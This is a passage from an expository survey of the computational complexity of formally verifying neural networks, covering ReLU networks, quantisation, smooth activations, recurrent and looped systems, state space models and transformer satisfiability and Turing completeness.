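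With two inputs, each unit in the first hidden layer switches between active and inactive along a straight line. A hundred units give a hundred lines, which cut the plane into at most 5,051 pieces. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible combinations of active and inactive units, but almost none of these occur. Within each piece the first layer is linear, so the units of the next layer also switch along straight lines there. If that layer also has a hundred units, it cuts each piece into at most 5,051 smaller ones, for at most about 25.5 million in total.

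In general, the algorithm takes n^((ℓ−1)d) · poly(N) time, where poly(N) is some polynomial in N, the number of bits in the network's description. The network has d inputs and ℓ layers (counting the output layer), with at most n units in each hidden layer. The running time is polynomial for any fixed ℓ and d, but the exponent grows with both. A small image of 28 by 28 pixels gives the network 784 inputs, enough for a hundred units to produce all 2¹⁰⁰ patterns.

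For networks with few inputs, an algorithm would be much faster if d affected only a factor in front of the polynomial and not the exponent. A problem with such an algorithm is *fixed-parameter tractable* in d. Froese, Grillo and Skutella showed that this is true of deciding whether a single ReLU layer ever maps two different input vectors to the same output, which can be done in (d + 1)ᵈ · poly(N) time. With five inputs, the leading factor is 6⁵, or 7,776, for a layer of any size, whereas n⁵ is already 10¹⁵ for a thousand units.

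Verification probably has no such algorithm. Froese and colleagues prove this by a reduction from a graph problem, which asks whether a graph whose nodes have k colours contains k nodes, one of each colour, that are all connected to each other. The reduction builds a network with one hidden layer and only k inputs. It assigns each node a number, chosen so that the sum of any two numbers identifies the pair, as with 1, 2, 4 and 8. The network's largest output is k + k(k − 1)/2 (6 for k = 3) if the graph contains the k connected nodes, and at least 1 less if it does not.

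The graph problem is hard for W[1], a class that plays a role in this theory similar to that of NP in ordinary complexity theory. Researchers widely believe that W[1]-hard problems are not fixed-parameter tractable. Because the network has only k inputs, verification is also W[1]-hard with d as the parameter. For ℓ layers it is W[ℓ−1]-hard, so deeper networks correspond to higher levels of a hierarchy of presumably harder classes. Fixing the number of inputs and using depth as the parameter does not help, because deciding whether the output is ever positive is NP-hard even for networks with one input.

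Froese and colleagues also derived a lower bound of n^Ω(d), meaning that the exponent must grow in proportion to d, which would make listing the regions close to the best possible method. That bound assumed the ETH, which has now been refuted. It follows from a bound on finding groups of connected nodes, which Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) lists among the consequences of the ETH. The refutation does not by itself provide a faster verifier, and the W[ℓ−1]-hardness does not depend on the ETH.

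### Settling for an estimate

A reasonable estimate of the robustness radius or the largest output may be all a developer needs, but it can be just as hard to compute as the exact value. Weng and colleagues proved in 2018 that the robustness radius is hard to approximate. Froese, Grillo and Skutella describe this result as applying to networks with one output and an unlimited number of layers.

Finding the largest output is hard even with a single hidden layer. Subtracting n/2 − 1 from the output of the 3-SAT network makes its maximum 1 if the formula is satisfiable and at most 0 if it is not. An estimate guaranteed to be within some factor of the true maximum, even a factor of a million, would be positive exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so computing it would solve 3-SAT. Froese and colleagues prove that approximating the maximum within any factor is NP-hard, and W[ℓ−1]-hard in the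 number of inputs.

Verifiers would also like to know a network's *Lipschitz constant*, the largest factor by which the network can magnify a change in its input. If the constant is 5, a change of size 0.01 to any input moves the output by at most 0.05. Froese and colleagues show that computing the constant exactly is NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer, and that approximating it within any constant factor is NP-hard for networks with two or more.

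These results rule out fast estimates with a guaranteed quality on every network, but a fast method can still return an upper bound that is always safe and sometimes far too high.

### Computers round their numbers

The proofs so far assume exact arithmetic, but real hardware rounds every result to a fixed number of bits. Developers often go further and *quantise* a network, storing its weights with low precision to save memory and time. Rounding can change a network's output, so a proof about the exact network may not hold for the one that runs. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) cites work from 2021 in which this mismatch invalidated formal guarantees.

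A quantised network is no easier to check, even though it has only finitely many inputs, because the 3-SAT construction still works when numbers are rounded. The construction's weights and constants are simple numbers such as 1/2 and 1, which low-precision formats represent exactly, and its sums never exceed the size of the formula. About 20 bits before the binary point are enough for a formula with a million clauses.

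A quantised network is no harder to check, as long as the specification consists of linear inequalities. If the weights are already rounded and written out, each number in an input has about as many bits as a weight. An input that violates the specification is therefore a short certificate, which we can check by running the network with the same rounding rules.

A 2021 paper by Henzinger and colleagues proved that verifying quantised neural networks is PSPACE-hard, but not that polynomial memory is enough to solve the problem. It also used a richer specification language, bit-vector logic, which can refer to individual bits of a number, for example to require that the last two bits of the output are 0. Alsmann and colleagues point out both facts because many readers have taken the paper to show that quantisation raises the complexity from NP-complete to PSPACE-complete. They attribute the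 increase to the specification language, not to quantisation.

Their own results show that the language is not sufficient by itself. The way an instance describes the arithmetic matters as well:

| Arithmetic | Linear inequalities | Bit-vector logic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights already rounded and written out | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Fixed-point, with the number of bits as part of the instance | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
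| Floating-point, with a fixed exponent length and the remaining precision as part of the instance | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Floating-point, with both lengths as part of the instance | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXP |

In the lower three rows, the instance contains an unrounded network and an instruction such as "run this with 1,000,000 bits". The instruction is short, but it lets each input number have a million bits, so a bad input may be exponentially longer than the instance. If the specification uses linear inequalities, a network that has a bad input also has a short one, but a bit-vector specification can rule out the short ones.

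Alsmann and colleagues show that polynomial memory is enough for fixed-point arithmetic by processing the long numbers one bit at a time, starting with the least significant, as in addition by hand. The procedure only has to store the carries, the rounding information and the pattern of active units, which take little space however long the numbers are. Floating-point numbers are harder to handle this way because adding a large number to a small one requires shifting the small one so that their digits line up. The shift can be exponentially long, and the procedure would have to store all the bits in between. It is unknown whether polynomial memory is enough for floating-point arithmetic.

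The top row of the table applies to networks that run on ordinary hardware with 8, 16 or 32 bits, so accounting for rounding leaves verification in the same complexity class. This removes one possible reason for ignoring rounding, though it does not make existing verifiers correct for rounded arithmetic.

### Sigmoid and tanh units

Some networks use smooth activation functions instead of ReLU, such as the sigmoid function eˣ/(eˣ + 1), which rises from 0 to 1, or tanh, which has a similar shape but rises from −1 to 1. A network with these functions is not piecewise linear, so guessing which units are active does not reduce the problem to a linear program.

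Exact verification of such networks may not even be decidable. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) connects the question to a problem that Alfred Tarski posed in the 1950s. Tarski had found an algorithm that decides every statement about the real numbers built from addition, multiplication, comparisons and the phrases "for all" and "there exists". He asked whether an algorithm still exists if the statements may also contain the exponential function. The 2023 paper proves that Tarski's question is equivalent to whether verification is decidable for networks that may use ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a logarithmic activation called NLReLU, which outputs ln(max(0, x) + 1).

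One direction of the equivalence is fairly direct. The exponential function can express all four activations, so an algorithm for Tarski's problem would answer any reachability question about these networks. The other direction requires expressing multiplication and exponentials with units that can only add, scale and apply an activation. Logarithms make this possible, since ln(uv) = ln u + ln v, and y = eˣ means the same as x = ln y. Tarski's problem also allows "for all", while reachability is only about whether a suitable input exists. This difference doesn't matter, because an earlier theorem shows that every statement about the reals with the exponential function has an equivalent that uses only "there exists".

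The equivalence is for the four activations together. For networks with only sigmoid units, it shows that an algorithm for Tarski's problem would be enough, but not that one is necessary.

Tarski's problem may well have a positive answer. Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie proved that an algorithm exists if Schanuel's conjecture is true. The conjecture is a statement in number theory about how exponentials of different numbers can be related. *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field* (Berarducci and Gallinaro, March 2026) gives a new proof that still assumes the conjecture.

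Borderline cases make exact answers difficult. Suppose the specification requires the output to stay below 0.9, and the largest output is either exactly 0.9 or slightly less. Computing that output to more and more digits will eventually reveal any difference from 0.9, but if there is none, the computation can never safely stop.

A small tolerance avoids this. In the version that *Iterated Narrow Networks* studies, the verifier must report a violation if some output comes within δ of the forbidden region, and must certify the network if every output stays more than 2δ away. In between, either answer is acceptable. With a limit of 0.9 and δ = 0.01, the verifier must report a violation if some output reaches 0.89, and must certify the network if all outputs stay below 0.88. The verifier is still sound, because it never certifies a network whose output can reach 0.9. It is incomplete, because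 it can fail to certify a safe network, but only one whose largest output is between 0.88 and 0.9.

With this tolerance, the problem is NP-complete for tanh, sigmoid and nearly every other common activation function, even if each layer has at most six units. It is in NP because rounding a bad input to polynomially many digits and computing each activation approximately changes the output by less than the tolerance. It is NP-hard because networks with smooth units can approximate the hard ReLU networks of width 4 closely enough, using two more units per layer. The tolerance makes the problem provably decidable without assuming any conjecture, but the worst case is still as hard as for ReLU networks.

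## When does running a network in a loop make checking undecidable?

A single pass through a network always ends, but many systems feed a network's output back in as its next input. A recurrent network reads a text one symbol at a time and carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. A controller steers a machine, observes the result and repeats. Such a loop may run without limit, and the numbers passed along can serve as memory. If those numbers can have arbitrarily many digits, a network in a loop can simulate any Turing machine, so the halting problem makes it undecidable in general whether such a network will ever stop.

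### Storing a tape in a number

Siegelmann and Sontag (1991), in *Turing Computability with Neural Nets*, constructed a recurrent network of fewer than 100,000 units that simulates a universal Turing machine, which can run any other Turing machine from its description. Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, reduced this to 1,058 units. The number of units stays fixed however long the computation runs, so the growing tape has to be stored in the units' values.

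The 1992 construction splits the machine's tape at the head into two stacks, which are lists that change only at the top. Moving the head takes a symbol off one stack ("pop") and puts it on the other ("push"). The network stores each stack as a base-4 fraction q, using the digit 1 for the bit 0 and the digit 3 for the bit 1, as the narrow networks above do. The stack 101 is 0.313 in base 4, or 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 55/64, and an empty stack is 0.

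The units compute σ(z), which equals z between 0 and 1, is 0 below that range and 1 above it. Two ReLU units can do the same, since σ(z) = max(0, z) − max(0, z − 1). The stack operations are then simple formulas:

- Read the top symbol s: σ(4q − 2)
- Pop s: 4q − 2s − 1
- Push s: q/4 + (2s + 1)/4
- Test whether the stack is empty: σ(4q), which is 0 for an empty stack and 1 otherwise

Here they empty the stack 101:

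| Stack | q | 4q − 2 | Top symbol | q after popping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 101 | 55/64 | 1.4375 | 1 | 4 × 55/64 − 3 = 7/16 |
| 01 | 7/16 | −0.25 | 0 | 4 × 7/16 − 1 = 3/4 |
| 1 | 3/4 | 1 | 1 | 4 × 3/4 − 3 = 0 |

The network can read the top symbol because there is a gap between the values of q for 0 and for 1. If the top symbol is 0, q lies between 1/4 and 1/2, and if it is 1, q is at least 3/4. No stack has a value between 1/2 and 3/4, so the formula can rise from 0 to 1 there. Ordinary binary has no such gap, so the formula would have to get steeper as the stacks got longer, but in a fixed network its slope cannot change.

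The network also has to choose an operation according to the machine's current state. The obvious way is to multiply each possible result by 1 or 0 and add them up, but these units cannot multiply two values. Jordan Pollack, who had proposed an earlier universal network, conjectured that multiplication was necessary. Siegelmann and Sontag avoided it by using the cut-offs in σ. To pop a stack when a control signal c is 1 and leave it alone when c is 0, the network computes

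σ(4q − 2s + 3c − 4) + σ(q − c).

If c is 1, the first term is the popped stack and the second is 0. If c is 0, the first term is 0 and the second is q.

So no algorithm can decide whether a given unit in such a network ever takes the value 0. Siegelmann and Sontag note that the question is decidable for networks whose units output only 0 or 1, because N such units have at most 2ᴺ states.

### A controller that counts

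*The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) uses whole numbers instead of storing a tape in a fraction, so its proof does not depend on infinitely fine measurements. The paper studies a ReLU network that controls a *plant*, the engineering term for the system being steered. In the proof, the plant's new state is just the network's output, so the difficulty comes entirely from the loop.

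The network simulates a program with two counters, whose instructions can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1, or jump to another line if a counter is 0. Such programs are Turing-complete. The network has three inputs, the current line number p and the counters c₀ and c₁, and its three outputs are their next values. To tell whether the program is at line 5, say, it can compute

a = max(0, 1 − max(0, p − 5) − max(0, 5 − p)),

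which is 1 if p is 5 and 0 for every other whole number. If line 5 adds 1 to the first counter, the new value is c₀ + a. If it is a jump, max(0, a − c₀) is 1 only when the program is at line 5 and the counter is 0. All the instructions run in parallel, but only the one for the current line changes anything.

Reachability is therefore undecidable for controllers with three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers, even if all the weights are whole numbers and the system always starts at (0, 0, 0). It is also undecidable with a single hidden layer if the number of inputs and outputs can grow with the program.

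If a violation occurs from a given starting state, running the system from that state will still eventually find it. Schilling and Zimmermann show that reachability remains semi-decidable for a whole region of starting states if finite automata can describe the plant. This covers plants that switch between several linear rules, such as some models of adaptive cruise control.

### Limiting the number of passes

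The difficulty of checking a looped network depends on the limit on the number of passes. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm consider ReLU networks with four inputs, four outputs and at most four units per hidden layer. They ask whether applying the network repeatedly ever takes a point from the input region to the output region.

| Limit on the number of passes | Complexity of reachability |
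| --- | --- |
| Written in unary | NP-complete |
| Written in binary | NEXP-complete |
| None | Undecidable, but semi-decidable |

A limit of 1,000 written in unary takes 1,000 strokes, so we can chain 1,000 copies of the network into one deep network without making the instance much longer. This reduces the problem to checking a single pass, which is in NP.

A limit of about a trillion passes takes only 40 binary digits to write. The chain of copies can therefore be exponentially longer than the instance, and so can the shortest description of a bad input. Like other NEXP-completeness results, this result does not depend on P ≠ NP. The problem is NEXP-complete because the verifier has to consider every starting tape that the input region allows. If the starting tape were given, the problem would be EXP-complete.

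If the loop can run for any number of steps, checking can be undecidable even for one fixed network. When the network simulates a universal Turing machine, its starting point can encode any program, so no algorithm can tell for every starting point whether the network will reach the output region.

Estimating the worst-case output is no easier. Getting within a fixed error smaller than 1/4 is NP-hard if the limit is written in unary, NEXP-hard if it is written in binary, and undecidable if there is no limit.

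### Starting points that are not tapes

The binary case needed a new construction because verifiers usually use box-shaped input regions. A box that contains all the starting tapes also contains many points that represent no tape. For example, 1/8 is 0.02 in base 4, and neither 0 nor 2 is an allowed digit. Earlier constructions left open what the network does from such a point. It might reach the output region even though the Turing machine accepts no tape, and the reduction would fail, much as the first attempt to encode 3-SAT failed because of the input 1/2.

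We cannot fix this by adding layers that turn every point of the box into a valid tape. There is a gap between any two valid codes, and a continuous function cannot jump over it, so the extra layers would have to send the whole box to the same tape.

*Iterated Narrow Networks* flags invalid points instead. Its network keeps the left part of the tape in one coordinate, the machine's state and the right part of the tape in another, and intermediate results in a third. The fourth coordinate is the flag, which starts at 0. Before the network reads the first digit of a number x, it sets z = 4x and computes the error

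max(0, 1 − z) + max(0, 1/2 − |z − 5/2|).

The error is 0 if z lies between 1 and 2 or between 3 and 4, which are the ranges for the digits 1 and 3, and positive elsewhere. The flag then takes the larger of its old value and the error, so it can never decrease.

For x = 1/3, which is 0.111… in base 4, z is 4/3 and the error is 0. For x = 1/8, z is 1/2, the error is 1/2, and the flag stays at 1/2 or more forever. The output region requires the flag to be 0, so no run from this point reaches it. An invalid digit deep in the tape is not detected until the machine's head gets there, but it has no effect on the simulation before then.

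The undecidable case does not need the flag. The proof can start from one valid point, which represents a blank tape.

### Recurrent networks that process text

The networks discussed so far receive no input after they start. A recurrent language model reads one symbol per step and assigns probabilities to what comes next, either another symbol or the end of the string. It stops when the string ends, but strings can be any length, so there is no fixed limit on how many steps it can run. Chen, Gilroy and colleagues used this in *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (2017) to prove that several practical questions about single-layer ReLU models are undecidable.

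One question is whether a model is *consistent*, meaning that the probabilities of all finite strings add up to 1. If they don't, sampling text from the model may never finish. The proof uses a model that simulates a Turing machine in its hidden state and can only write the letter "a" or stop. While the machine runs, the probability of stopping shrinks quickly, from about 12% to 1.8% to 0.2%, and the total probability of ever stopping stays below 15%. If the machine halts, the probability of stopping rises toward 1. The model is therefore consistent exactly when the machine halts.

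Whether two models are equivalent, meaning that they assign the same probability to every string, is also undecidable. In this proof, one model stops with probability 50% at every step. The other does the same, except at the step where the simulated machine halts, if there is one, when the model stops with probability 73%. The two models are equivalent exactly when the machine never halts. A developer who compresses a model therefore has no general method for checking that the smaller version assigns exactly the same probabilities. It is also undecidable whether a model can be reduced to a given number of hidden units without changing any probability.

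A search for a model's most likely string can be guaranteed to end and still take too long to be useful. For an arbitrary model, it is undecidable whether any string has a probability above a given threshold. For a consistent model, we can list strings and add up their probabilities until one string exceeds the threshold or too little probability remains for any other string to exceed it. This search always ends, but Chen and colleagues use the busy beaver numbers to prove that no computable function of the model's size bounds the length of its most likely string.

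State space models are a newer kind of recurrent network that developers use as an alternative to transformers. Each layer updates its memory by a linear rule and then applies a nonlinear function. In *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, Alsmann and Lange (2025) study how hard it is to determine whether such a model accepts any input. A safety check can take this form, for example if the model is supposed to reject every input that contains a suspicious symbol.

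This problem is undecidable too. The input lists the steps of a supposed run of a two-counter program, and the model only checks them. Its first layer computes the counters by adding 1 or −1 for each step. The problem remains undecidable even if the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, because a counter cannot exceed the number of steps. For a run of a million steps, about 20 bits per counter are enough.

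### What changes with fixed precision

The undecidability proofs all need numbers that can grow without limit, either in size or in number of digits, and real hardware does not provide them. A standard 64-bit floating-point number has 53 significant bits, and each base-4 digit takes two, so it can hold a stack of only about 26 symbols. Every pop also multiplies any rounding error by 4, so an error of one part in a trillion grows to about 1 after 20 pops.

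Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct*, note that a recurrent network with D units of k bits each is a finite automaton with at most 2ᵏᴰ states. We can therefore decide whether the network ever reaches a forbidden state by searching the graph of its states, as we can for the restricted programs that Rice's theorem does not cover. But even ten units of 8 bits allow 2⁸⁰ states, or about 10²⁴, and a thousand units of 16 bits allow about 10⁴⁸¹⁶.

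The search does not need to store the whole graph, and in several cases the problem is PSPACE-complete. Alsmann and Lange prove this for state space models with a constant number of bits, if each component of the memory is rescaled separately at a rate that can depend on the input. With unlimited precision but a cap on the input's length, written in unary, they show that the problem is NP-complete. *On the Complexity of Bounded Time and Precision Reachability for Piecewise Affine Systems* (2016) gives similar results for piecewise affine functions applied repeatedly. Without either bound, reachability is undecidable in two or more dimensions. It is PSPACE-complete with bounded precision, and NP-complete or co-NP-complete with bounded time, depending on the form of the question.

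An undecidability theorem about exact arithmetic limits verification tools that model networks with exact numbers, as many do. No such tool can be sound, complete and certain to finish on every network that runs for an unlimited time. The theorem does not show that a deployed network is impossible to check. To avoid this limit, an engineer can limit the running time, model the deployed network's rounding, restrict the kind of network or accept "don't know" as an answer.

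*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) considers systems such as ACAS Xu, which helps aircraft avoid collisions. The safety problem is undecidable for plants with nonlinear dynamics, whatever the controller. The method therefore computes a set that contains every state the system can reach within a time limit. If the set contains no unsafe state, the system is safe for that long. If it does contain one, the system may still be safe, because the set can also include states the system can't reach.

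The theorems also don't show that a particular controller is hard to check. Suppose a controller must keep the distance to a target from exceeding 1, and it halves that distance at every step. If the distance starts at 1 or less, a one-line proof shows that the controller meets the specification. The networks in the undecidability proofs have weights chosen to run programs, and those that store a tape in a fraction have to magnify small differences to read the fraction's later digits. *Iterated Narrow Networks* conjectures that networks that never increase the distance between two points avoid the NEXP-complete and undecidable cases, but nobody has proved it.

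## Can a transformer be checked over inputs of every length?

A transformer, the kind of network behind most large language models, reads a whole text at once instead of one symbol at a time. A transformer that only classifies text runs a fixed number of layers and always finishes. But its specification may cover texts of every length, and checking it is then undecidable in some cases and requires an enormous amount of computation in others. A transformer that generates text also runs in a loop, so the halting problem applies again.

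### Attention and the satisfiability problem

A transformer turns each symbol of its input into a vector, or list of numbers, and usually adds a *positional encoding*, a vector that depends on the symbol's position. Each layer then updates the vector at every position using *attention*. For position i, the layer computes a score for each position j, normally from the dot product of a vector derived from i and one derived from j. It converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, takes the weighted average of the vectors at all positions, and passes the result through a small feedforward network.

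Deployed models convert scores into weights with a function called softmax. Theorists often use "hard" attention instead, because it can pick out one exact position. For three positions with scores 2, 2 and 0, the weights are:

| Kind of attention | Rule | Weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax | in proportion to e raised to the score | 0.47, 0.47, 0.06 |
| Average hard | equal shares for all the highest scores | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
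| Unique hard | everything to one of the highest scores, here the rightmost | 0, 1, 0 |

A transformer *accepts* a string if its output at the last position passes a fixed test, such as being above 0. The *satisfiability problem*, also called non-emptiness, is to decide whether a given transformer accepts at least one string, of any length. As with state space models, a safety check can take this form. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) gives the example of a transformer that should accept a file only if every key in it is immediately followed by a value. A violation is a string that the transformer accepts even though it contains a key with no value immediately after it.

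### Undecidable when numbers can grow

Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange prove that satisfiability is undecidable for a class of *encoders*, which are transformers that read text without generating any. These encoders use average hard attention and exact arithmetic, and they can process the attention scores with a ReLU network. Their positional encoding supplies both the position i and the sum 0 + 1 + … + i.

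The proof uses a tiling puzzle on a triangle. The top row has one tile, the next has two, and so on for any number of rows, with a prescribed first and last tile. The puzzle is undecidable because the triangle can grow until a simulated Turing machine halts. A string lists the tiles row by row, and the transformer has to check that neighbouring tiles match. A tile's right-hand neighbour is the next symbol. If the tile is in a row of n tiles, its neighbour in the row below is n symbols later. For example, the third symbol is the second tile in the row of two, so the tile below it is the fifth symbol.

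If we count positions from 0, new rows begin at 1, 3, 6, 10 and so on, which are the sums in the positional encoding. Two layers use these sums to work out the row and column of every tile. To look up the tile at position t, a layer gives each position j the score −|t − j|, which is highest when j = t. The transformer therefore accepts exactly the strings that list a correct tiling, so an algorithm for satisfiability would solve the puzzle.

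As with state space models, the problem remains undecidable at *logarithmic precision*, where the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the string's length. For a string of a million symbols, the largest sum fits in 39 bits.

Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange left open whether their results also hold for softmax. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025), in *The Counting Power of Transformers*, have since proved undecidability for softmax transformers with only two attention layers and no positional encoding. Their proof makes all the attention scores equal, so attention takes a plain average. If a coordinate is 1 at every "a" and 0 elsewhere, its average y is the share of a's in the string. The network can then multiply y by the share of b's. Each position computes max(0, y − (1 − u)), where u is 1 at a "b" and 0 elsewhere. This equals y at the b's and 0 elsewhere, so averaging it gives the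 product.

Repeating this lets a transformer test any polynomial equation in the numbers of a's, b's and other symbols. For example, one such transformer accepts a string with x a's and y b's if x² = 2y² + 1. It accepts "aaabb", since 3² = 2 × 2² + 1. No algorithm can decide for every polynomial equation whether it has a solution in whole numbers (the negative answer to Hilbert's tenth problem). Satisfiability is therefore undecidable for these transformers too, even at logarithmic precision.

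### Limiting the length or the precision

Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange found two ways to make the problem decidable:

| Restriction | Other assumptions | Complexity of satisfiability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum length, written in unary | the class of transformers includes the encoders above | NP-complete |
| Maximum length, written in binary | the same | NEXP-complete |
| Fixed number of bits | softmax or average hard attention, with a positional encoding that repeats after a fixed period | in NEXP |
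| Fixed number of bits | any positional encoding, and numbers that stay at the maximum when they overflow | decidable, NEXP-hard |

If inputs have a maximum length, the verifier can guess a string within that limit and run the transformer on it. As with loops, a limit written in binary can be exponentially larger than the size of the problem instance.

With a fixed number of bits, a transformer can distinguish only finitely many situations. If its positional encodings are periodic, we can shorten any long enough string without changing the output by cutting out a piece whose length is a multiple of the period, because the remaining symbols keep their encodings. The shortest accepted string is therefore at most exponentially long, and guessing it takes nondeterministic exponential time (NEXP). Nobody has shown that the problem is NEXP-hard with periodic encodings. The NEXP-hardness proof needs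 other encodings, because the transformer has to recognise when a string is too long.

### Counting to a doubly exponential number

The argument about cutting out a piece fails if the transformer uses *masking*, where each position can attend only to earlier ones, much as in language models. Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that, even with fixed-precision integers, satisfiability is EXPSPACE-complete for masked transformers with unique hard attention and no other information about positions.

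Their construction starts with a transformer that accepts only strings that count. In the four-bit version, a string is a series of blocks, each with a number, a letter and the separator #:

```
0000a#0001b#0010c#0011b# ... 1111b#
```

At each #, attention picks the nearest earlier #, and the network compares the numbers that precede them. The number has gone up by 1 if one bit has changed from 0 to 1, every bit to its right has changed from 1 to 0, and every bit to its left is the same, as when 0111 becomes 1000. The network also checks that the count starts at 0000 and ends at 1111, and that the letters follow a rule, here that every second letter is b. The string has 16 blocks and 96 symbols. With N bits it has 2ᴺ blocks, while the transformer's size grows only polynomially with N.

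The strings can be made longer still by restarting the count at 0000 after each 1111. Each pass is now one row of a tiling, the number in a block is its column, and a tile replaces the letter. Each tile has to match the tile in the previous block and the tile in the same column of the previous row. To find the tile in the previous row, the transformer scores each earlier block by how many bits of its column number agree with the current one. All the earlier blocks in the same column tie for the highest score, and the transformer picks the rightmost, which is the most recent. It can therefore check a tiling of a strip of width 2ᴺ and any height. Deciding whether such a tiling exists is the EXPSPACE-complete puzzle from the first section.

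A row can also represent the tape of a Turing machine that counts in binary. With column numbers of ten bits or slightly more, the tape can hold a 1,024-bit number. Counting through all 1,024-bit numbers takes more than 10³⁰⁸ steps, and each step needs its own row. So the shortest string that a fairly small transformer accepts can be more than 10³⁰⁸ symbols long. In general, the length is *doubly exponential*, at least 2 to the power of 2ᴺ.

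By the hierarchy theorems, no algorithm solves an EXPSPACE-complete problem in polynomial time, or even with polynomial memory, and this holds whether or not P = NP. Deciding whether two of these transformers accept the same strings, called *equivalence*, is also EXPSPACE-complete. For deterministic finite automata, both problems take only polynomial time.

Converting the transformer to an automaton does not help in the worst case. If an automaton accepts any string at all, it accepts one no longer than its number of states, so an automaton equivalent to the transformer above needs more than 10³⁰⁸ states. A recurrent network needs at least 1,024 bits of hidden state for the same task, and this number doubles each time N increases by 1. Bergsträßer and colleagues call transformers *succinct* for this reason.

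The complexity of satisfiability depends heavily on the tie-breaking rule. If every layer attends to earlier positions and picks the leftmost of the highest scores, the transformer can find the first matching block but not the most recent one, and satisfiability is in NEXP. Verification might therefore be easier for transformers that cannot run such large counters.

### From hard attention to softmax

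Deployed models use softmax, and it is unclear how much of the EXPSPACE result applies to them. Every fixed-precision softmax transformer accepts the same strings as some transformer with unique hard attention, so fixed-precision softmax cannot recognise anything that unique hard attention cannot. This does not extend the hardness result to softmax transformers, which might be unable to run the counters or might need to be much larger to do so. Bergsträßer and colleagues leave this question open.

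Softmax gives every position some weight, which makes it hard to pick out one position in a long text. If one position scores 10 and a million others score 0, the first gets only about 2% of the weight. A network can compensate with larger differences between scores, but the differences it needs grow with the length of the text.

### Transformers that reread their own text

A language model adds each token it generates (a word or part of a word) to its input and runs again, so its own text can serve as memory. Jorge Pérez and colleagues first proved that text-generating transformers are Turing-complete in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2019). William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal published another construction in 2024, with a fixed number of layers and a precision that grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. Both proofs use hard attention and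 assume that the model can generate as many tokens as it needs.

The basic idea is that each new token records one step of a Turing machine, including the new state, the symbol written and the direction of the move. Before the next step, the model has to determine which symbol is on the current cell of the tape. It can add up the moves so far to find the cell, then look up what the machine last wrote there.

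So if there is no limit on how many tokens a model can write, no algorithm can decide for every model and prompt whether the model will ever write a given token. This difficulty arises even when checking a single prompt, whereas for encoders it came from having infinitely many inputs to check.

*Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) gave the first proof for softmax. Finding the right cell of a tape is difficult with softmax, so the proof simulates a program with counters instead. Each token records an instruction, and a counter's current value is its starting value plus all additions minus all subtractions so far. Attention can compute this by averaging over the text. The proof multiplies the attention scores by the logarithm of the text's length and lets some units jump from 0 to 1. To handle arbitrary inputs, it also uses relative positional encodings,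 which depend on pairs of positions.

Jiang and colleagues also trained transformers on tasks such as recognising prime numbers and checking multiplications. With relative positional encodings, models trained on binary inputs of up to 100 symbols were 100% accurate on inputs of 201 to 300 symbols. Without these encodings, accuracy at that length was 0%. So training can produce solutions that work on longer inputs, at least for these tasks.

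Low precision need not prevent a transformer from running long computations. In *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) fix a limit on the number of steps and let the number and size of the layers grow with the logarithm of that limit. They estimate that rounding to bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, is then accurate enough for texts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens. No single model of this kind is Turing-complete, but checking one is still hard. A limit of 2ⁿ steps requires a network of only polynomial size in n, so deciding whether such a model eventually answers "yes" to a given prompt is at least as hard as every problem in EXP.

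### Context windows, token budgets and external memory

Real models can read only a limited amount of text at once, called their *context window*. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, points out that a deterministic model with such a limit is equivalent to a finite automaton. If the window holds 4,096 tokens and the vocabulary has 50,000, there are about 10¹⁹²⁴⁷ possible full windows. Because this number is finite, whether the model ever writes a given token is decidable. We can run the model until it writes the token, stops, or repeats an earlier window, which means it is in a loop, although this may take far too long.

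The limit disappears if the model can use an external memory. Schuurmans connected Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B to a simple store of named values. In each cycle, a short program fetches a prompt from the store, gives it to the model, and saves the values the model returns. Given suitable prompts, the system simulates a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols. To verify this, Schuurmans only had to check the model's answers to the few prompts that can occur, at most one for each combination of state and symbol, rather than understand its behaviour in general.

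Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, used no separate store. In their system, a small window moves along a text from the beginning while the model adds its output at the end. The text between the window and the end works as a queue of unlimited length. They reduced a universal Turing machine to 2,027 rules for what to add, and confirmed that Gemini 1.5 Pro applies each rule correctly with a single system prompt. In ordinary generation, by contrast, the window always contains the latest tokens.

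A context window limits memory more than it limits time. Brösamle and Eckstein also study models that regularly write a summary and continue from it alone. The longest text such a model has to read depends on how much memory the simulated machine needs, and the computation can run for many more steps than would fit in that text. In their experiments, small models that used summaries solved very hard Sudokus, while models of the same size without summaries failed once the text became too long.

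A token budget limits the running time directly. If a deterministic model may generate at most 100,000 tokens, we can check its behaviour on one prompt by running it. Checking every prompt this way is impractical, because there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ prompts of 1,000 tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000. If a system saves notes in files or calls itself, the budget has to cover the whole system, because a limit on each call doesn't limit the total.

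### Graph neural networks

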